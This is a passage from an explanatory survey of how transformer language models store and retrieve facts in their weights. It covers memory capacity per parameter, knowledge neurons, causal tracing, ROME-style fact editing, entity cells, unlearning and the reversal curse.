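With a language model, researchers can at least estimate the key for Italy by running a prompt about it and recording the activations. But the vector for "Italy" varies from sentence to sentence. If we delete the fact about Rome using an estimated key k′ instead of the true key k₂, the remainder v₂(k₂ − k′)ᵀ stays in the matrix and disturbs other answers. If we use (0.8, 0.6) as the key for Italy, the output for France becomes (0.88, −0.16) instead of (1, 0). Paris is still clearly the best match, but errors from many such deletions could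 build up.

Training writes something like key-value pairs into the weights. In plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, each example changes a linear layer by the product of the layer's input and a correction signal. The trained layer is therefore its starting weights plus a sum of these products. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) builds on this to express a trained layer as a function of its training examples. However, each correction depends on the whole network's error at that moment, so it is not a neat value like "Paris". Thousands of sentences about Paris also each add their own correction.

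Real MLP layers are also nonlinear, because of the function *f*, and some sets of facts can't be stored without this nonlinearity. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give an example in which Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. Suppose a layer receives the person's vector plus the relation's vector. If the layer is linear, Boston's score minus New York's is a number for the person plus a number for the relation. This difference must be positive for Jack's birthplace and Alice's workplace, so the numbers for Jack, Alice, birth and work must add up to more than zero. It must be negative for Jack's workplace and Alice's birthplace, so the same four numbers must add up to less than zero. These requirements contradict each other, so a linear layer can't store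 all four facts.

Huang and colleagues' MLP solves this with hidden units that respond to combinations. The unit for Jack's birthplace, Boston, has a key equal to the "Jack" vector plus the "born in" vector. The question "Where was Jack born?" matches that unit with strength 2. It also matches the units for Jack's workplace and Alice's birthplace, both New York, with strength 1 each. Simply adding the strengths would leave Boston and New York tied at 2, but the layer squares each strength first, which gives Boston 4 and New York 2.

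In this design, one can delete Jack's birthplace by removing the units that hold it. But the design needs three hidden units for every possible combination of subject and answer, or 3 million units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. Huang and colleagues note that Nichani's earlier construction lets the vectors overlap and needs a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts. Mixing facts therefore lets a model fit more of them into a limited number of weights.

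### How many bits fit in one weight?

A fact with 1,024 equally likely answers contains 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out the right one. Storing F facts, each with V equally likely answers, takes F log₂ V bits, however the weights are arranged. Researchers can therefore measure a model's capacity by training it on data with a known amount of information and checking how much it retains.

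Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens, so that there were no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the same sequences using the model's predictions, and counted that reduction as the amount the model had memorised. For example, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, that token takes one bit instead of 11.

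They then repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The amount memorised rose at first and then levelled off, which gave the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. The average across models was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage. Their main estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

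Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts instead. They trained models on controlled datasets of fact triples such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated that the models held about 2 bits of this knowledge per parameter, even with each weight reduced to 8 bits. They also report that the models could use the knowledge flexibly in other tasks, which is not possible with random strings.

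Morris and colleagues call their own figure slightly larger and say that the earlier one was estimated via quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li present the 8-bit result as a check that their figure holds after quantization. The type of data more likely explains the difference, since a model only has to reproduce random sequences, whereas it has to be able to use facts to answer questions. The amount of training may matter too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, so a model near its capacity limit saw each sequence tens of thousands of times. On their two largest datasets, where each sequence appeared less often, the models stored less, and the researchers expected the total to rise with longer training. Allen-Zhu and Li also say that training duration affects capacity.

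Measured capacity depends heavily on the setup. In a third measurement, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris's method to very small transformers that had to learn one random label for each four-token input, and found only about 0.785 bits per parameter. The figures of 2 and 3.6 are useful for rough estimates, but they don't apply to every transformer.

### From bits to facts

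At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The number of facts that fit depends on the size of each fact. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 preprint from the company Pine AI, Bojie Li estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits, since there are roughly 500 plausible years. The model would then have room for about 1.6 billion founding years, or 2.8 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter.

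These figures are upper limits, because the same weights also support grammar, reasoning and everything else the model does. If a tenth of the capacity at 2 bits per parameter went to founding years, about 160 million of them would fit.

Real models recall much less about obscure subjects than these limits would allow. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in model size added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. Even the largest model could not reliably name the field and one real work of researchers with 10 to 50 citations. At 2 bits per parameter, that model has room for more than 300 billion founding years, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main problem. It seems more likely that obscure facts come up too rarely in training.

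Some of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Among these models, the total number of weights predicted factual accuracy better than the number used per token. That makes sense if facts are stored in weights that the model uses only when those facts are relevant.

But models don't store everything item by item. When Morris and colleagues switched from random sequences to real text, their models memorised individual passages until they were nearly full, then began to improve on text they hadn't seen. One theory is that once a model can no longer memorise each passage, it has to share information between them. Similarly, Network A may have learned one rule about animals instead of 16 separate propositions. But running out of space can't be the only reason models learn rules. Song and Ye's small models learned division in modular arithmetic,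 where numbers wrap around as on a clock, without memorising the examples first, even when they had enough capacity to memorise them all. Song and Ye suggest that a model learns the rule first if it can do so faster than it can memorise the examples.

### Memories built by hand

Capacity measurements show how much a trained model stores, but not how its weights store it. Several groups have therefore constructed weights that store a chosen set of facts without training the layer. If a constructed layer is about as efficient as a trained one, the trained layer may store facts in the same way.

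Nichani and colleagues gave the first such construction for MLP layers with a proven capacity close to the theoretical limit, though the remaining gap could still be large in practice. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the gap with a two-stage layer. The first stage maps each key to a compressed version of its value, and the second expands this into a vector that picks out the right answer. The layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction, and its parameter count grew with the number of facts at about the same rate as in trained layers.

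They also found that capacity depends on how the vectors for the possible answers are arranged. Suppose two answers have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0). If the first answer is correct and the layer outputs (1, 0), the scores are 1 and 2, so the second answer wins. To select the first answer, the layer has to output a vector such as (−1, 0), which gives scores of −1 and −2. A measure of how easily the answers can be told apart predicted how large both constructed and trained MLPs needed to be, with an R² above 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit).

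Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, return to the sum of key-value products, which researchers also call a Hebbian memory. Their nonlinear version squares the similarity between keys. In the example with France and Italy, this would reduce the overlap from 0.6 to 0.36 and increase Paris's lead over Rome from 0.16 to 0.256. When the vectors point in random directions, they prove that the right answer leads by at least

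1 − C√(F log F / (*m d*))

where F is the number of facts, *m* is the number of hidden units, *d* is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. The part after the minus sign is the interference. Four times as many facts roughly doubles it, and four times as many hidden units halves it. The number of facts that fit is nearly proportional to the number of weights, which is the best any design can achieve.

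A small lead is enough if the layer receives exactly the right key, but attention usually delivers a slightly wrong one. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that had to find a key hidden among irrelevant tokens and pass it to an MLP layer. The layer by itself could recall every fact when the smallest lead was just above zero, but the whole transformer kept making mistakes until that lead was clearly larger. A layer can therefore store more facts than the rest of the model can reliably use.

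They also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a sum of outputs for stored examples, weighted by the similarity between each example and the current input. This doesn't show that the layer contains separate facts, even though it sounds like the hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon challenged their critics to find. The equation holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not they express facts. If there are more examples than hidden units, the examples also necessarily overlap, and removing one from the sum changes the answers to others.

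### When the embeddings hold the facts

All of these constructions treat the vectors for subjects and answers as given and store the facts in the layer between them. But training also adjusts the embedding table, which contains the initial vector for each token. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that the facts can be stored in the subjects' vectors, and the MLP layer can select the one needed to answer the question.

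In this scheme, the vector for a physicist born in London already contains "London" and "physicist", added together in superposition. The relation in the question determines which part the MLP passes on, and the MLP suppresses the rest. The length of the vectors and the size of the MLP grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from a thousand subjects to a million doubles them. Every subject still needs its own vector, so the total number of parameters is about the same, but the facts are stored in those vectors rather than in the MLP.

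The researchers trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts and found that the models learned roughly this arrangement. They then froze the MLP layer and gave the subjects new vectors for an entirely different set of facts. The frozen layer picked out the right answers without further training, which a key-value store for the original facts should not have been able to do.

The scheme also shows why questions with several steps are difficult. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one go, the model must either look up each step in a very large MLP or store in x's vector the answer to every possible chain of relations. With ten relations and three steps, that is 1,000 answers for each subject. If the model writes down the intermediate answers, it only needs to look up one fact at a time.

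Large language models can't work in exactly this way, because most names consist of several tokens and have no single entry in the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that similar vectors might form in the middle layers, though their experiments on large pretrained models are only preliminary. This would fit the finding that GPT-2's early MLP layers enrich the vector for "Iron Man" before attention extracts an attribute from it. The early layers would still have to store the facts needed to build that vector, so the MLP layers as a whole wouldn't act only as a selector. But the effect of an edit would depend on which layer an experimenter changes, because removing one attribute from a subject's vector could delete a single fact, whereas damaging the selector could affect the same kind of fact about every subject.

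## Can one fact be located, changed or deleted by itself?

We could subtract a single fact from the small matrices in the previous section because we had put it there and knew its key and value. In a trained model, researchers have to find the fact first. By 2022, two lines of work had made this look possible. In one, researchers identified small groups of neurons that seemed to express a particular fact, and in the other, they rewrote a chosen fact by changing a single matrix.

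### Knowledge neurons

A neuron here means one hidden unit of an MLP layer, with its key and its value. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". To do this, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability responded at each step.

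A neuron can score highly because it helps with the wording of one prompt, even if it has nothing to do with Dublin. Dai and colleagues therefore took about nine differently worded prompts per fact from ParaRel, a dataset curated by experts, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left about four neurons per fact, out of almost 37,000. They had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so the number four is not a discovery about BERT.

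Changing these neurons gives better evidence. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only because they were active had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09.

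Still, a 29% cut leaves most of the probability in place. When the researchers tried to replace an answer by rewriting the neurons' values, BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. They had more success with whole relations, though this damages every fact of that type at once. Zeroing the 20 neurons most common among facts about birthplaces roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on birthplace prompts, meaning it predicted the answers much less well, but raised perplexity on other prompts by only 1.1%.

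### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of activation patching called causal tracing. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Tracing a fact takes three kinds of run on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
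- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but copy one activation back from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information that helps to produce the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from MLP layers. Restoring their contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, which fits the path from subject to answer that Geva and colleagues later traced.

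Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a subject and output what the model has memorised about it. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

They tested this by writing new facts into one of the layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the layer's second matrix as a linear associative memory and adds a single table of numbers to it:

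Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key k\* is the layer's activation at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random pieces of preceding text. The value v\* is found by searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The layer's current output is Wk\*, so the required correction is v\* − Wk\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer receives on Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the correction's effect along directions common among those keys.

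The matrix for France and Italy in the previous section shows how C helps. To make Madrid, (0, 1), the capital of France, we must change the matrix's output for France by (−1.36, 0.52). A simple correction along the key for France would also affect Italy, because their keys overlap by 0.6. But if we calculate C from the two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), and its dot product with the key for Italy is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The edited matrix has rows (0, 1.50) and (1.00, 0.25). All four weights have changed and the matrix now gives Madrid for France, but its output for Italy is unchanged. A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so C can reduce the interference but can't remove it.

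In their main test, Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", into GPT-2 XL one at a time. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one. ROME succeeded on the edited prompt in essentially every case and on rewordings in 96.4% of cases. The edits were not supposed to change answers about similar subjects, and the true answer remained more probable on 75.4% of those prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training of one layer changed the target just as reliably but lowered that figure to 40.4%. The knowledge-neuron method barely worked on this model. The false answer was more probable in 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% before.

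The edits also affected the text the model generated freely. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as working with a fellow physician and inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before. This looks much more like a change to the model's belief about Curie than a swap of one word.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

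ROME's success does not by itself show that it edits the layer where the model stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, tracing each fact and editing it at nine different layers. If editing replaces a stored record, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

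The study found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar for other editing methods, whose success varied more, and for other tasks, including erasing a fact.

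Their explanation is that a token's vector gathers information over many layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If that is right, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the edited layer, or even that the edit removed it. Tracing doesn't show where a fact is stored either, because it follows activations, and information can pass through a layer whose weights did not supply it.

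ROME probably also writes facts differently from the way training does. Its update is one column multiplied by one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this simple form to identify the edited layer. Facts learned in training presumably do not leave this pattern, because otherwise the method could not tell edited layers from unedited ones.

These findings undermine claims about where a fact is stored, but a fact could still be functionally discrete, like the word processor's sentence that is stored in scattered pieces. To find out whether an edit changes only one fact, researchers have to check what else changes besides the model's answer about that fact.

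### Grammar neurons and reworded questions

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. Using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which were not part of the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

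Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The similarity they find between facts and grammar doesn't establish this, because the same kind of weight could serve both. Their better evidence is that ROME's edits can fail to carry over when a prompt is reversed or reworded. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

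Their symmetry test also requires the edited model to agree that Rome is the capital of Canada, but the model completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This objection is weaker than the one about Ottawa, because the edit made Rome the capital of Canada without removing it as the capital of Italy, so either answer is acceptable. Meng and colleagues had themselves reported that edits work in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to Seattle and Seattle to the Space Needle takes two edits. The proposition that Ottawa is Canada's capital is the same whichever name comes first, so ROME seems to change only an association from a subject to an answer, rather than a full proposition.

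### Different neurons for different wordings

Even questions that ask for the same fact in the same direction may depend on different neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, identified the knowledge neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated the share that appeared for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three search methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B.

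The researchers chose the threshold, but the overlap was small both above and below it. Even for the "consistent" facts in Llama 3, only about 16% of the neurons recurred under Dai's method. Chen and colleagues propose what they call query localization, in which neurons are tied to queries rather than facts, and attention selects the neurons that suit the wording.

They then tried to delete facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero, using either the neurons for one wording or those for all the wordings together. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were as follows, with 1 as the best possible score in the middle three columns:

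| Type of fact | Neurons deleted | Success on original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

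For an inconsistent fact, deleting the neurons for one wording left the other wordings almost untouched. Deleting the neurons for every wording affected more of them, but it also damaged many unrelated answers and doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. The perplexity figures are rough because they come from samples of only five passages each. The low success rates are stronger evidence, since most attempts failed to delete even the consistent facts. These neurons are evidently not a complete record of the fact, though a better method of finding the relevant weights might succeed more often.

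### Facts that should change together

When one fact in a model is changed, the facts that follow from it should change too. An edit that moves the engineer Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to Harvard should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded on about 90% of rewordings of the edited fact but only about 50% of consequences like this one.

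*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and provides a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. Prominent editing methods often failed to make them, even though the benchmark only tests facts within two steps of the edited one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) studies the opposite problem, unwanted changes to other knowledge, which it attributes mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors. Research on ripple effects has continued, for instance in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

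If Ramsey and colleagues are right, editing one fact should mainly cause unwanted changes to others, because the weights behind one fact also serve others. But an edit that changes Humphrey's university to Harvard and leaves his city as Dublin is too narrow. The model may store the city separately from the university, or it may work out the city from a record of the university that the edit didn't reach.

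Small side effects matter more when someone makes many edits. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models with inserted facts. The volunteers found ROME's text more faithful to the new fact but slightly less fluent than text from a gentler form of further training. These results came after a single edit, which is all ROME was designed for. A thousand edits would add a thousand corrections to the same matrix, each based on an estimated key, and their errors would not necessarily cancel out.

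### Cells for Barack Obama and Paris

The strongest recent evidence for local storage concerns the subjects of facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or work. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

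They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" about 200 well-known entities. They measured each neuron's activation at the last token of the name, relative to its usual level on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

S = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

The top neuron is therefore one that responds strongly, and about equally, whatever the prompt asks about the entity. For 99% of entities, it was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. However, the ranking used only two prompts per entity, and among about half a million neurons, some will respond similarly to both by chance. The ranking alone is weak evidence, so the argument depends on what happens when someone changes the neurons.

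In one test, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by numbers as low as −3. Doing this to the Obama cell reduced the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump only fell to 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this sort. But a negative multiplier makes a cell subtract what it normally adds, instead of just switching it off, so a fall in recall doesn't by itself show that the model needs the cell.

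The other test was to activate a cell when the prompt didn't name the entity. The researchers asked "Who is the spouse of X?", replaced the vector at "X" with an average over many entities, and activated the Obama cell there. They tried this on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated no cell or the wrong one. They tried several strengths for each entity and kept the best, which inflates the result but could hardly account for such a large difference.

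Other model families gave weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Entities for which activation then worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the cell that responded to Obama's name usually responded to misspellings of it too, and one cell responded to "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues infer that the cells represent identities, not strings of letters. But in their list of cells, Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Each longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers measured at the end of the name, so some cells may respond to a final word rather than to an identity.

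Even a perfect entity cell would not hold a proposition, because "Barack Obama" is neither true nor false. The cell seems to help the model recognize whom the text is about, and Yona and colleagues think it gives access to facts that the model stores in a distributed form elsewhere. Suppressing it therefore affects the model's recall of his wife, birthplace and party together. If Henry lost his memory in this way, he would forget everything about his car keys.

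The cells show that a model's knowledge of one subject can be separable from its knowledge of another, at least for some famous subjects in one model. To separate two facts about the same subject, an experimenter would have to intervene after the model has identified that subject. Yona and colleagues tried to separate such facts in one case. They searched for a vector that would change the model's answer about Obama's spouse when added at the cell's layer, while penalising changes to six other facts about him. This intervention altered activations, not weights.

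### Unlearning

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A common one continues training in reverse, making the unwanted answers less likely. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues report in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026) that such methods work on small sets of facts but are hard to extend to larger ones, and that they often harm the model's general abilities or erase related knowledge.

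TOFU, a standard benchmark for unlearning, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The aim is to make a model that has unlearned some of the authors statistically indistinguishable from one that was never trained on them. Invented authors make this comparison possible, because keeping Shakespeare out of a model's training data would mean removing a great deal of other text.

A model could give the same answers as one that never learned certain facts and still have those facts in its weights, so a wrong answer or a refusal is not enough to show that a fact has been deleted. A stricter test is to retrain the model on a few of the supposedly deleted facts and ask about the others. If it then answers correctly, and could not have inferred the answers from the few, its weights must have kept the other facts.

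### Keeping the facts in a database

Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by trying to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They used a language model to mark up Wikipedia with database lookups. Just before a sentence gives Napoleon's date of birth, for example, the marked-up version has a lookup for (Napoleon, Birth Date), followed by the date that the database returns. The database contains 54.6 million facts in this form.

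Training normally penalises a model for every token it fails to predict. Here the penalty is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for tokens that the database returned and 1 for almost all others. The model gets no reward for predicting the returned date, and by the time it has to write the date in the sentence, it can copy it from the lookup. It therefore learns when to ask and what to ask for, with little reason to memorise the answer.

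A limited-memory model with 382 million parameters matched the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, and did as well on tests of general language understanding as a standard model trained on the same text. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the relevant database entries for TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, the model lost the target facts but kept its general performance. The software can detect when a lookup finds nothing.

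This is close to the semantic network that Ramsey and colleagues compared with Network A, but facts that the mark-up missed can still end up in the weights. The lookup also accepts approximate matches, so a deleted fact might remain in another entry with slightly different wording. But someone can search the database for such entries, which is not possible with weights.

### How separate are the facts in the weights?

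None of the experiments on ordinary models removed a single proposition from the weights as cleanly as a person can forget where their keys are while remembering everything else. ROME comes closest, but it overwrites an answer instead of deleting a fact, and the old fact can reappear when someone reverses the question. Deleting knowledge neurons removes too little or too much, and suppressing an entity cell affects recall of a whole subject rather than one fact.

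These failures don't show that the 1990 argument was right. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to pick out one proposition in Network A, but Meng and colleagues changed what a much larger network wrote about Pierre Curie with almost no effect on what it wrote about Robert Millikan. Researchers still have to estimate the keys that a model uses, so a failed deletion may reflect the limits of their tools more than how the model stores facts. The evidence so far suggests that some associations can be changed with little effect on unrelated ones, but that these associations are often narrower than the propositions people would use to describe them.

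## Do different questions about a fact draw on the same stored record?

A database stores the capital of France in one record. Looking up the capital of France, searching for the country whose capital is Paris, and checking whether the capital is Lyon all use that record, so the answers agree, and correcting the record corrects all of them. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trace the description of a model's weights as a knowledge base to work such as Petroni and colleagues' *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), and test whether the weights behave like one.

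ROME had already given some reason to doubt that different questions about a fact draw on the same stored record. An edit that made Rome the capital of Canada left the model's continuation of "Ottawa is the capital of" unchanged. The editing method might have caused this, so facts that models learned in training provide better evidence.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each. When the facts were written with the description first, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they were written with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Bigger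 models, more data and extra facts written in both orders didn't help. Models could easily reverse a sentence in the context window, so they were capable of the logic, and the problem lay in what training had put in the weights.

A linear associative memory shows how this can happen. If it holds one fact, W = v kᵀ, presenting the key k returns the value v, but presenting the value gives

W v = (k·v) v

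which is only the value again, multiplied by a number. We could recover the key by multiplying from the other side, since vᵀW = (v·v) kᵀ, but a layer in a transformer only multiplies in one direction. The matrix therefore contains enough information to answer the reverse question, but running the layer doesn't produce the answer. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows that a failure to answer doesn't prove that the information is missing.

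Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of real celebrities, and it answered correctly in 79% of cases. When they took those correct pairs and asked for the child instead, it answered correctly for only 33%. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each pair in each order.

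Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this uncertainty by writing the training text themselves. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, they trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which always began with the person's name. If each biography came in several wordings and orders, the models could answer questions such as where a person was born almost perfectly, even for people who weren't in the practice questions. But when the models were given a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer and asked for the first name, they were almost never right. Accuracy improved only when the training biographies put some of these details before the name. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) similarly reports that as models memorised more facts from Wikidata, a large public database, in one direction, their answers in the other direction barely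 improved.

A model can also recall a whole fact but fail to give part of it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give someone's full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, and still fail when asked for the year alone. After training on 10,000 examples, a model judged whether a person was born in an even-numbered month with 75.9% accuracy, or 94.2% if it first wrote down the month.

A database can also list every entry about a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented diaries and asked for all of one person's entries. Large enough models learned to produce the right entries and then stop, but models did better when the training text put each person's entries in one document.

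Different training can reduce the reversal problem, so Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that language models cannot serve as databases is probably too sweeping. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once in reverse order with names kept intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. However, this second method teaches the model each fact in both directions, which would be necessary if the two directions needed separate records.

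### When does a fact become available?

Questions can differ in what the model must do with a fact, as well as in direction. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva compared such kinds of question, which they call tasks, using OLMo 3, whose developers published copies of the model saved throughout training. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version at 105 of these checkpoints on 230 facts, including countries' capitals and the cities where companies are headquartered. They counted a fact as available for a task from the first checkpoint at which the model's average probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6.

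If every task reads the same record, a fact that is available for one task should be available for any other task that the model can already do. They express this as

E(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(E(*f*, other tasks), E(*t*))

Here E(*f*, *t*) is the checkpoint at which fact *f* becomes available for task *t*, and E(*f*, other tasks) is the earliest checkpoint at which it is available for any other task. E(*t*) is the point at which the model can do task *t* for at least a quarter of the facts. For example, the model could fill in blanks from about step 70,000 of training and answer open questions from about step 85,000. If it could already complete "The capital city of France is ___" at step 70,000, and both tasks use the same record, it should be able to answer the open question about France by step 85,000.

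Facts missed this deadline in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter version. With stricter and looser thresholds, the rate varied between 33.5% and 50.9%. The smaller model's results differed considerably by task:

| Task | Example | Facts available on time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | The capital city of France is | 31.9% |
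| Fill in a blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two options is *not* the capital? | 41.9% |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | 65.3% |

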